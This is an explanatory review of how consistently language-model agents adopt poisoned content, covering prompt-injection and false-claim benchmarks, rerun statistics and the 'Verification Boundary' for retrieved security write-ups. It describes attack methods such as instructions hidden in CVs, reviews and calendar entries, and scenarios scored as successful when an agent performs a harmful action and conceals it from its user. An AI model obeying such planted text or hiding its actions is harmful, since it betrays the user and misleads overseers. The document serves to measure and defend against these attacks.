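# Consistency of poisoned-content uptake by language-model agents across tasks and model families

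## What does it mean for an agent to take up poisoned content consistently?

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, reading material and calling tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. Agents sort email, answer research questions, repair code and shop. Nearly all of that work involves text that strangers wrote. Poisoned content is text or data that an outsider places where an agent will read it, in order to change what the agent concludes or does.

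Poisoned content sometimes misleads agents, but how regularly it does so is harder to settle. The same false web page might mislead Claude, GPT, Gemini and their successors, or it might mislead only one model, once. A company that tests its agent against known attacks is assuming that those attacks work regularly. If they succeed at random, one model passing a test is weak evidence that it will resist the same attack later, or that another model will.

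### One stream of text

The model runs inside a harness, ordinary software that calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back. The loop continues until the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call, which may take hundreds of calls. Each new prompt begins with the complete previous one, so a web page that the agent opened at step 3 is still in the prompt at step 40, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space.

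The user's request, the retrieved documents and the tool results therefore all reach the model as text in one context. Codex labels the parts to indicate how much weight each should have, but nothing forces the model to follow the labels. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A programmer can write a database query so that the engine never interprets a customer's input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can train a model to give less weight to orders inside a document, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them, so one has to measure how often it still does.

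Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The operator keeps a collection of documents, a search component (the retriever) picks the ones most relevant to the question, and the harness puts them into the prompt. The model can then use material that is newer or more specialised than its training data. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, built such a system for agents that look for security holes in software, with 8,651 write-ups in the collection. They point out that the result depends on the integrity of the collection and the retriever as well as on the model. A single bad write-up can affect the result if the retriever ranks it near the top.

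### False claims and injected instructions

A false claim misinforms the agent but contains no instructions. Suppose someone asks an agent to plan a Tuesday in town, and a travel page wrongly lists the museum as closed on Tuesdays. The agent plans competently from this false information and leaves out the museum.

An injected instruction tells the agent to do something its user did not ask for. David C describes a recruiter whose software uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process.

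Obeying orders planted in a document is different from accepting claims planted in one. An agent could in principle refuse every order it finds in a document, but it has to accept some claims, because it reads documents to get information. A pattern in how agents respond to one may not hold for the other. The experiments mostly keep the two separate. Park and colleagues disguise their poisoned content as security knowledge and give the model no orders. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that write long research reports, also excludes instruction attacks and plants only documents that argue for a false conclusion.

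Tampering with a model's training data is different because it changes the model itself rather than the content the model reads during a task.

### What counts as uptake

Uptake, or adoption, means that the agent's conclusions or actions come to depend on the poisoned content. Suppose three agents open the travel page. The first also finds Tuesday hours on the museum's own site and plans the visit. The second plans the visit too, but notes that a travel page wrongly lists the museum as closed. The third drops the museum from the day without saying why. Only the third shows uptake. A researcher who counted every agent that read the page would overstate uptake, and one who searched the answers for the false claim would find the second agent and miss the third.

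Careful studies write this into their scoring rules. Zhu and colleagues count a report only when it endorses the false conclusion as its own, not when it merely mentions, quotes or refutes it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 attack scenarios against command-line agents, applies a similar rule to injected instructions. An agent may notice, quote or reason about the injected text, but it counts as compromised only if the text influences what it does or decides. *Not an A11y* (2026), on agents that operate Android phones, goes further and separates four stages: exposure to an instruction; its adoption into the agent's reasoning, memory or plan; a first step toward the attacker's goal; and completion of that goal.

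The gaps between these stages are large. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, pop-ups got agents to engage with the planted content in 52.4% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 17.1%. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached the injected content in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. An earlier figure for the same model was 62.8%, but the paper attributes most of that to faults in the test, in which some of the content never arrived and the scoring was wrong.

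Scorers disagree about partial influence. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) used two judges to score 14,560 runs. The judges found similar rates of completed attacks (5.6% and 5.3% of runs) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). By the first judge's count, poisoned content reached the model in a further 21.6% of runs that met neither criterion. Including those runs would inflate the uptake rate by counting exposure as uptake.

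The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with resistance when it never encountered the poisoned content. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a trap of invented papers into a citation network. Llama 3 70B, now an old model, seldom fell into the trap. But only eight of its runs (1.8%) involved enough reading to test it, and it fell into the trap in seven of them. Zhan and colleagues class agents that read this little as untested.

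### The two main counts

Uptake of injected instructions is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the instruction. For false claims, this account uses the poison adoption rate (PAR) of Park and colleagues, the share of runs in which the agent's strategy is based on a claim found only in the poisoned document. If the claim also appeared in other documents or in the model's training data, the agent might have arrived at it without the poison. Zhu and colleagues guard against this with a control condition that has no misleading document. None of the reports in that condition adopted the false conclusion, compared with an average of 54.7% when one misleading document was present.

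An attack success rate (ASR) depends on how a study defines success, and definitions vary. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), an attack succeeds once the agent follows a malicious link. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't mention it in its final reply to the user. Studies also count attempts differently. The competition's 271,588 attempts include abandoned drafts of attacks, which lower the rate, whereas Nguyen and colleagues ran each attack in a fixed set once on every suitable task.

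Even within one study, the measured ASR depends on the scorer. Nguyen and colleagues report a mean ASR of 19.6% when a language model judges the runs and 15.4% when a program checks for concrete traces such as an altered file. For GPT-5.4, the program gives the higher rate, 19.6% compared with 12.6% from the judge. So a rate of 5% in one paper and 20% in another may describe equally vulnerable agents. Comparing models within one study and under one scorer is much safer, and is all that is needed to assess consistency.

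### Four senses of "consistent"

In the most basic sense, an agent is consistent if it takes up the poisoned content again when the same run is repeated. A model samples its output, so the same prompt can lead to different actions, and an attack that succeeded once may fail on a second run. Other kinds of consistency depend on this one, because if an outcome does not recur on the same model, there is little reason to expect it on a different one. Nguyen and colleagues collected a single run for each combination of model, task and attack. That is a sound way to estimate a model's overall rate over about 1,600 runs, but it is weak evidence that any particular combination fails reliably.

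Consistency can also mean that a pattern holds across tasks. For example, agents might accept claims they cannot check, whether they are planning a day out or analysing a security hole. Or it can mean that the pattern holds across model families, a family being one developer's line of models. Park and colleagues tested this by showing the same poisoned write-ups to Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Finally, it can mean that the pattern holds across generations, the successive releases within a family, which they tested by comparing Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.6. An attack could easily be consistent in one of these senses but not the others, for example by working on every Claude release but on no model from OpenAI or Google.

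The four senses have little to do with how often uptake happens, and the invented figures below show why. Each of four models runs ten times on each of six items, where an item is a fixed combination of task and poisoned content. Each cell gives the number of runs with uptake.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel page with a wrong closing day | 9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
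| Recipe blog with a wrong oven temperature | 8 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Forum post with a wrong bus fare | 7 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| CV that orders an approval | 0 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Product review that orders a purchase | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Calendar entry that orders a click on a link | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| **Uptake rate** | **40%** | **40%** | **70%** | **25%** |

Models A and B have the same overall rate but take up none of the same items: A accepts false claims and ignores orders, while B does the reverse. Model C takes up poisoned content nearly three times as often as D, yet the two rank the six items in exactly the same order. A reader who saw only the bottom row would group A with B and put C and D at opposite ends. A single run can also mislead. The product review succeeds on model C in five of ten trials, so one trial would be as likely to record a yes as a no.

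Real results have this ambiguity. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same ASR of 8.4% under the judge model's scoring, or roughly 134 and 151 compromised runs respectively. These rates are consistent with the two sets of runs involving largely the same attacks on the same tasks or having almost nothing in common.

Consistency therefore depends on whether a model takes up the same items each time, not on how many it takes up. A model that always takes up the same one item in a hundred is highly consistent. If a model instead has a 50% chance of taking up any item on each exposure, it is not consistent at all, though it is far more dangerous to use.

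### Two rival claims

One claim is that models differ in how often they take up poisoned content, but that which items each model takes up is close to random. If so, knowing that an item worked on Claude would not help predict whether it would work on GPT, once GPT's overall rate is known.

The other claim is that uptake depends on properties of the content, the task or the available evidence. If so, the same items should keep succeeding across reruns and models, and someone who knew the relevant property could predict which items those would be. Park and colleagues take this view of false claims, whose adoption they call "systematic rather than random". It may not hold for injected instructions.

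Shared failures alone are not enough to decide between the two. If two models each take up nine of the same ten items, they must have at least eight in common, whatever the cause. The evidence has to come from overlap beyond what the models' separate rates would produce, which statistics such as lift and the transfer rate help to measure.

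## How can systematic uptake be told from chance?

Measuring overlap beyond chance requires a set of items that every model has faced, counts of the successes on each model and on both, and an estimate of the overlap expected by chance. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (TRAP) is a good benchmark for learning the method because it defines success simply and reports enough figures to reconstruct the counts.

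TRAP tests web agents on clones of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each site has three harmless tasks, such as finding a deadline in an email or collecting the negative reviews of a pizzeria. TRAP pairs each of the 18 tasks with 35 versions of an injected instruction, which combine seven styles of persuasion with five methods of manipulating a language model, for a total of 630 items. The instruction to click a button or link appears somewhere an outsider could write, such as a review or a calendar entry. Because a single click counts as success, there is almost no doubt about whether an attack worked, although the click reveals little about how much harm would follow.

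A model's base rate is the share of all items on which it shows uptake. TRAP tested each model once on each item, so the base rate equals the ASR: 13% for GPT-5, 17% for Llama 4 Maverick, 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. All six models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so how the rates can be used matters more here than their values.

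### One pair of models

GPT-5 clicked on 80 of the 630 items and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 128. According to TRAP, the transfer rate from GPT-5 to Sonnet is 90%, meaning that 72 of the 80 items that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on Sonnet. By subtraction, 8 items succeeded only on GPT-5, 56 only on Sonnet, and 494 on neither.

| | Sonnet clicked | Sonnet did not click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 clicked** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
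| **GPT-5 did not click** | 56 | 494 | 550 |
| **Total** | 128 | 502 | 630 |

Sonnet clicked on 128 of the 630 items, or about 20%. If its clicks were unrelated to GPT-5's, it should also have clicked on about 20% of the 80 items GPT-5 clicked on, which is about 16 (80 × 128 / 630). The observed overlap is 4.4 times as large. This ratio is called the lift, and it would average 1 if the two models' clicks were unrelated.

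Lift uses only the shared successes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, uses all four cells:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the models did the same thing, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. GPT-5 and Sonnet did the same thing on 566 of 630 items, or 90%. Because both models rarely click, they would agree on 72% of items by chance, mostly by not clicking. Kappa is therefore (0.898 − 0.721) / (1 − 0.721), or about 0.64, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

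Lift and kappa both have a ceiling when the models' base rates differ. DeepSeek-R1 clicked on 273 items, including 71 of GPT-5's 80. That overlap is almost as complete as Sonnet's, yet the lift is only 2.0 and kappa only 0.26. If R1 had clicked on all 80, the figures would still have been only 2.3 and 0.32. A low kappa between a model that clicks rarely and one that clicks often is therefore poor evidence that they are susceptible to different items.

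The same calculation for all fifteen pairs of TRAP models gives lifts between 1.8 and 4.5. All are well above 1, so the models do not each fall for their own random selection of items.

### What the shared items have in common

A lift of 4.4 shows that some items succeed more easily than others on both models, but not why. In TRAP, one clear reason is that both models clicked mostly on buttons. GPT-5 made 77 of its 80 clicks on buttons and only 3 on links, and Sonnet made 113 of its 128 on buttons.

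The calculation can account for a shared preference for buttons over links. TRAP assigned buttons and links "alternately" to its tasks but doesn't give the exact split, so this estimate assumes that half of the items, 315, had buttons. If GPT-5 and Sonnet had only this preference in common, they should overlap on 77 × 113 / 315 of the button items and 3 × 15 / 315 of the link items, about 28 in all. That lowers the lift from 4.4 to 2.6, so a good part of the agreement between the two models comes from the interface.

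Some of the remaining overlap may come from the tasks. All 35 items of a task have the same form, so in the main data the effect of the button is hard to separate from the effect of the task. TRAP also reports a smaller test that used 35 injections on a single email task, each as a button and as a link. GPT-OSS-120B and Sonnet each fell for 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links, and Gemini for 66% and 9%, so the button has an effect of its own, at least on that task. But if all the button clicks of GPT-5 and Sonnet came from just four tasks, or 140 items, the overlap expected by chance would be about 62 and the lift only 1.2. TRAP does not break the overlap down by task, so we can't tell how close the real figures are to this extreme.

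Wording mattered less than whether the attack used a button or a link. Pooled over the six models, success rates ranged from 18% to 32% across the seven persuasion styles and from 15% to 31% across the five manipulation methods. Buttons accounted for three and a half times as many successes as links. The most effective wordings differed between models, but buttons accounted for at least 70% of the successes on every model.

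If six models from five developers all click buttons more readily than links, that is systematic uptake, even if an obvious common factor explains the agreement. The adjustment tests only whether two models still agree once that factor is removed.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) makes a similar adjustment with far more data, though for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Models trained by the same recipe were vulnerable to similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.81. After the paper removed the average effects of the jailbreak template and the harmful behaviour requested, the correlation fell to 0.42, compared with 0.37 for models trained by different recipes. These two broad features of the prompt therefore accounted for roughly half of the correlation. The rest was agreement about particular prompts, which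 was only slightly higher among models that shared a recipe.

### Why transfer looks one-way

Each row of TRAP's transfer matrix, below, takes the items that succeeded on one model and gives the percentage that also succeeded on each of the others. The item counts for Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemini are calculated from the published percentages.

| Succeeded on | Items | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
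|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | – | 73.8 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 82.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 56.7 | – | 77.9 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 56.2 | 63.3 | – | 69.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | – | 67.3 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 32.8 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 59.9 | – | 76.0 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 26.0 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 47.6 | 53.5 | – | 39.1 |

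Attacks that worked on GPT-5 seem to work on nearly all other models, while attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 often fail on other models. TRAP concludes that transferability "correlates with model robustness".

Much of the difference between the two transfer rates is arithmetic. The same 71 items succeeded on both GPT-5 and R1, which is 89% of the 80 attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 and 26% of the 273 that succeeded on R1. For any pair of models tested on the same items, the ratio between the two transfer rates is fixed by the ratio of their success counts, whether the overlap is large or small. Because GPT-5 fell for only 80 items in total, at most 29% of R1's successful attacks could have transferred to it, so 26% is close to the maximum possible.

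Llama 4 Maverick's results help test the researchers' interpretation. Without an attack, it completed only 22% of the harmless tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 83% for Sonnet. Its low base rate of successful attacks is therefore probably due largely to incompetence, and it would be odd to call the model robust. Yet the attacks that succeeded against it transferred at an average rate of 70%, slightly higher than Sonnet's. Across the table, the average transfer rate always falls as the number of successful attacks rises, with no visible difference based on whether a model avoided attacks through caution or incompetence.

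Items that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on R1 89% of the time, and items that succeeded on Gemini did so 76% of the time. If the models were unrelated, both figures should be R1's base rate of 43%. A shared ranking of items from easy to hard would explain why both are far higher and why the figure for GPT-5's items is the higher of the two. The few items that succeed on a model with a low base rate are mostly the easiest ones, which then succeed on the other models too. The data therefore support TRAP's description of GPT-5's successes as an "approximate subset" of the others', but they give no reason to think that attacks which beat GPT-5 work by some deeper mechanism.

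### Repeating the same run

TRAP ran its full set once and a sample of 120 items three times. The attack success rate on the sample varied by less than 3%, so the average was stable, but the attacks may have succeeded on different items each time. In two runs with identical settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the link in a calendar injection once and dismissed it as a distraction the other time.

The overlap between models, however, puts some limit on how many clicks could be due to chance. If most of GPT-5's 80 clicks had been flukes, they would have been scattered across the 630 items, and 72 of them would have been very unlikely to land on items that also succeeded on Sonnet.

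In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made an early case for repeated testing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, an open-source framework that simulates office, travel, chat and banking software. Averaged over five malicious goals, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt. When the institute tried each attack 25 times, the figure rose to 80%, apparently because an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once.

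CAISI's point was that an attacker who can retry easily is more dangerous than a one-shot test suggests. The two numbers also show that, although results varied considerably between attempts at the same attack, the differences between attacks were larger. If every attack had had the same 57% chance on every attempt, practically all of them would have worked at least once in 25 tries, but about a fifth never did. Even an attack with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 tries 93% of the time, so most of that fifth must have had almost no chance of working. The others worked on about 71% of attempts, if 57% is a fair estimate of the average chance.

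Official practice has since moved towards attacks devised for the model under test. In the same 2025 post, CAISI reported that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had raised the success rate from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with the strongest new one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, recommends such contests because models become robust to known, fixed attacks. Contests give a better picture of what a determined attacker can do. But each model faces different attacks, so measuring consistency requires running a common set on all of them afterwards.

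### Attacks chosen because they worked

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition and reran each one on every model, including the one it had originally succeeded against. Many failed on their original model the second time, though on the Claude and GPT models at least half succeeded again. The rerun rate is the share of attacks that succeed again on their original model.

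When successful attacks are rerun, a success rate well below 100% is to be expected even if the model has not changed. Suppose 1,000 attacks are run on one model, of which 100 work half the time and 900 work one time in fifty. The first round yields about 68 successes, with 50 from the strong attacks and 18 from the weak ones. If those 68 are run again, only about 25 will succeed, or 37%. The rate drops because some of the attacks selected for having worked once succeeded by luck, which does not carry over to the rerun.

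Still, 37% is far above the 6.8% success rate of the whole collection. If all 1,000 attacks had been equally strong, the chosen ones would have succeeded at 6.8% again when rerun. A rerun rate above the base rate is therefore evidence that some attacks are consistently stronger than others, just as a lift above 1 is evidence that two models share those differences. Likewise, in the competition, only 0.5% of all attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, while at least half of the attacks chosen because they had beaten a Claude model worked again. The attempts include abandoned drafts, which exaggerate this gap but are unlikely to account for a hundredfold difference.

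Transfer to another model should therefore be compared with how often the same attacks succeed again on their original model. If half of a set of selected attacks succeed again on the original model and 40% succeed on another, switching models has lowered the success rate by ten percentage points, not sixty. TRAP tested every item on every model without first selecting successful attacks, so its transfer matrix avoids most of this problem. But without item-level reruns, we don't know how often attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 would succeed on it again.

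Repeated runs also allow a better estimate of the overlap between two models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every exam question five times. For each pair of models, it compares every answer from one with every answer from the other, for 25 comparisons per question, and counts how often both gave the same wrong answer. The chance baseline accounts for how tempting each wrong answer is in general, so two models score above it only if they agree more than expected from the question alone. An injection study could use the same design.

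### Clean runs

An agent sometimes does what an attacker wanted for unrelated reasons. For example, a coding agent may download a file because its task requires one, and a program that checks for downloads will record a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues inspected a sample of the runs on which their checking program and judge model disagreed, and found that such coincidences were the main reason the program flagged runs the judge had cleared. They are especially troublesome for a study of consistency, because if every model needs the download to complete the task, the program would record a successful attack on all of them and the models would appear to share a weakness.

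The remedy is to run the same task without the poisoned content as well, a control like the one Zhu and colleagues used for false claims. Nguyen and colleagues built this pairing into *INFUSE*. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), on training web agents in simulated websites, compares 9,449 pairs of runs with the same agent, task and random seed, one clean and one under attack. Agents did well in both runs of 48.9% of pairs and badly in both runs of 16.6%. They did well only in the clean run in 29.1% of pairs and only in the attacked run in 5.5%.

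Without the clean runs, we would know only that 45.7% of attacked runs went badly, and not that more than a third of those tasks had also gone badly without an attack. An attack is unlikely to help an agent with its task, so the 5.5% of pairs in which only the clean run went badly mostly reflect ordinary variation between runs. Two clean runs would differ about equally often in either direction, so at least about 5.5 points of the 29.1% are probably variation too. Subtracting them leaves a net effect of 23.6 points. This effect is damage to the user's task, which is broader than uptake. In 13.4% of the flips from good to bad, the agent took exactly the same actions and only its final message differed, for instance because it passed on a false notice that its submission had been blocked.

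### Errors by the judge

Most outcomes other than clicks require interpretation, and many studies leave the scoring to a language model. Nguyen and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with three human annotators on 219 runs. Its agreement with the human consensus had a kappa of 0.53. A majority vote of three judge models from different families reached 0.92, slightly above the 0.85 among the humans. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the humans saw a successful attack. The sample understates its usual accuracy, because the researchers deliberately included 100 runs on which the judge models disagreed. But when GPT-4o-mini scored a separate set of 388 runs twice, its two verdicts matched only 90.2% of the time.

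How such errors affect a measure of consistency depends on whether they are random. Suppose ten attacks succeed on both of two models, and the judge has an independent 60% chance of detecting each success. It will find about six successes on each model, of which fewer than four are shared, so a transfer rate of 100% will look like 60%. If the judge instead wrongly flags the same harmless behaviour on every model, uptake will look consistent where there was none. Using several judges helps with random errors but helps less with a bias they all share, which is why the comparison with humans matters.

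Studies of chat-safety benchmarks suggest that the problem is general. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed only the wording of its instructions. Scores moved by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright and not at all for harassment, and some models in the middle of the ranking changed places. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error of a safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. A full design with eight repetitions of everything would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

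### Separating item, model and run

Lift and kappa compare models two at a time. Ideally, an analysis would cover all the outcomes together and estimate how much of the variation comes from the item, how much from the model and how much from chance differences between runs. The tools for this exist, but no published study appears to have done all of this for injected instructions.

The intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends for agents, handles the luck of the run:

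$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between tasks divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated runs of the same task. It would be 0 if every task's attack had a 50% chance of success on every run, and 1 if half the attacks always succeeded and the rest never did. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ICC equals the expected kappa between two runs of the same model, so it can be compared directly with the kappa between two different models. The imaginary collection of 1,000 attacks has an ICC of 0.33.

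*Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports a regression over 1,917 runs of coding agents working in poisoned repositories. With the type of task and the agent's settings held constant, a terse, indirect request from the user lowered the odds of a successful attack by 29%. The regression separates the effects of an item's features from each other, but it can't separate them from chance because, as the paper notes, it does not estimate the variation between repeated runs.

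Item response theory, a toolkit from human testing, puts models and items on one scale. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 models and eight chat-safety benchmarks, none of which covers injected instructions. Their version gives the probability that model *m* responds safely to item *j* as

$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big)$$

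where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The model has an ability θ and the item a difficulty *b*. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The item's discrimination *a* sets how sharply the probability rises from there. One point above the difficulty, a model has a 73% chance on an item with a discrimination of 1 and a 95% chance on an item with a discrimination of 3.

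If a single ability governed all safe behaviour, it should account for most of the differences between models. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one factor explains 47% of the variance in the models' benchmark abilities, and three together explain 77%. For example, a model that is strict about refusing harmful requests is no more likely to be truthful. The method also needs many models. Even with a cohort of this size, the item estimates were unstable until the researchers added statistical constraints, so a fit to TRAP's six models would mean little. The researchers also collected only one response per model and item, so their estimates still partly reflect chance.

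*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the formula implies one ordering of models, in which the model that is better overall has the better chance on every item. Any departure from this is an interaction between model and item, meaning that particular items suit particular models. TRAP allows a rough test. Gemini fell for 192 items and Sonnet for 128, so Gemini should also have fallen for more of the 80 items that GPT-5 fell for, but it fell for 63 of them and Sonnet for 72. GPT-OSS-120B, which was also more vulnerable than Sonnet overall, fell for 65.

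GPT-5 and Sonnet may therefore share a profile that Gemini and GPT-OSS lack. Both complete over 80% of the harmless tasks, against 61% for the other two, so they may just be better at reaching the button. But a gap of seven to nine items in a single run is weak evidence, and ruling out luck would take repeated runs on those 80 items.

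## When do agents adopt a false claim from a retrieved document?

TRAP and CAISI's tests measured how agents respond to injected instructions. The most direct evidence on false claims comes from *Poisoned Playbooks*, in which Park, Choi and Nam conclude that adoption is "systematic rather than random". They suggest this is because agents adopt the false claims they have no means of refuting.

### The experiment

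Park and colleagues tested agents that look for security holes. Eleven tasks were practice challenges from Dreamhack, a training site, in which the solver has to find a way into a small program built with a deliberate hole. The agent can read the files that come with the challenge, such as source code and settings. Another eleven tasks used real vulnerabilities from CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws.

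The agent could also draw on the collection of 8,651 write-ups, in which people explain how they solved a challenge or how a flaw works. For each test, the researchers wrote one poisoned write-up containing a false technical claim. They either gave it directly to the model or placed it in the collection for the retriever to find. Giving it directly shows what a model does once it has the document. In the full pipeline, the retriever first has to find the document, and it may return other write-ups on the same subject as well.

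The models were Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which now have successors. The measure was the poison adoption rate (PAR). Agents that adopted a false claim dismissed a real flaw as harmless, pursued a flaw that did not exist, or found the right kind of flaw but reasoned wrongly about how it worked.

When the poisoned write-up was the only source on the point, Claude adopted its claim in 5 of 5 cases, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini each did so in 9 of 9. The researchers also tested Opus 4.6 on real vulnerabilities, where the results were split.

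| Vulnerabilities | Software | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented | Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0 of 3 |
| Recent, with a false claim about behaviour the agent could not observe | React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | 7 of 7 |
| Recent, but the model knew enough to reject the claim | Redis | 0 of 1 |

The severity of the flaw does not explain why some false claims succeeded and others failed. All eleven flaws score between 8.8 and 10 on the standard ten-point severity scale, and the four whose false claims failed score 9.8 or more.

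### The Verification Boundary

Park and colleagues explain the split by what the agent could have used to refute each claim. It has the material in front of it, such as the program's source code, which they call *S*. It also has what the model learned in training, *K*. Their Verification Boundary sorts any claim *c* into one of three levels:

$$L(c; S, K) = \begin{cases} \text{L1} & \text{if } S \text{ settles } c \\ \text{L2} & \text{if } S \text{ does not settle } c \text{, but } K \text{ is enough to judge it} \\ \text{L3} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

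They call the levels code-verifiable (L1), knowledge-verifiable (L2) and runtime-dependent (L3). L3 is named for the typical claim at that level in their study, which is about how software behaves while it runs. They report almost no adoption at L1, adoption that varies by model at L2, and almost universal adoption at L3.

Whether a false claim is L1, L2 or L3 depends on the claim, the files available to the agent, and the model. Suppose a write-up states that a certain calendar library rejects every date before 1970. The claim is L1 if the agent has a copy of the library's code, because it can look up the rule and see that the claim is false. It is L2 if the agent has only a program that uses the library, which isn't enough to check the claim, but the model remembers from training that historians use the library for nineteenth-century dates. It is L3 if the agent has no copy of the library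 and the library appeared after the model's training data ended. The same document can therefore be L2 for one model and L3 for another.

The formula also implies that further training can enlarge *K*, which moves some claims from L3 to L2, but adds nothing to *S*. Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted, but still adopted others. The clearest case is a false claim about a safeguard in the scripting engine of Redis, a widely used database. An earlier model generation adopted the claim, while Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts.

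A newer model might also reject more claims because it is generally more suspicious, even if it has no more knowledge of the subject. Opus 4.6's stated reason suggests that knowledge made the difference, but models' accounts of their reasoning are not always accurate. A simple check would be to ask both models about Redis scripting without the write-up.

Publication dates offer another check on the role of knowledge. Opus 4.6 adopted the false claim about the SharePoint flaw, although it may have seen some information about the flaw in training, possibly very little. Park and colleagues label all eight recent vulnerabilities "post-cutoff", meaning that they became public after the model's training data ended. But Opus 4.6's data run to August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, had published guidance on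 the flaw by 20 July.

The Redis flaw became public on 3 October 2025 (NCSC Ireland, 2025), after Opus 4.6's training data ended, yet this was the only recent case in which the model rejected the false claim. It cannot have learned about the flaw in training, so it probably relied on general knowledge of Redis, which fits the idea of L2 well. A vulnerability's date is therefore a poor guide to the level of a claim about it.

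### When the poisoned document is the only source

Park and colleagues use the term "information monopoly" for cases where the poisoned source is the only evidence the agent has on a point. Under a monopoly, agents consistently adopted false claims about runtime behaviour. They did so less often when there was moderate competing evidence, and not at all when there was strong counter-evidence in the code or in the model's own knowledge. Monopolies are most likely just after a vulnerability becomes public, when few people have written about it and an agent most needs outside information.

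*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gradient from a much larger experiment in a different setting. Six agents wrote claims into a shared memory, and a separate model then answered questions from that memory alone. The researchers had made up all the facts, so the model could not answer from its training. When the memory held no claims, the model declined to answer in all 1,551 tests. When the memory held one false claim and no true one, the model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on the model, over 553 tests in total.

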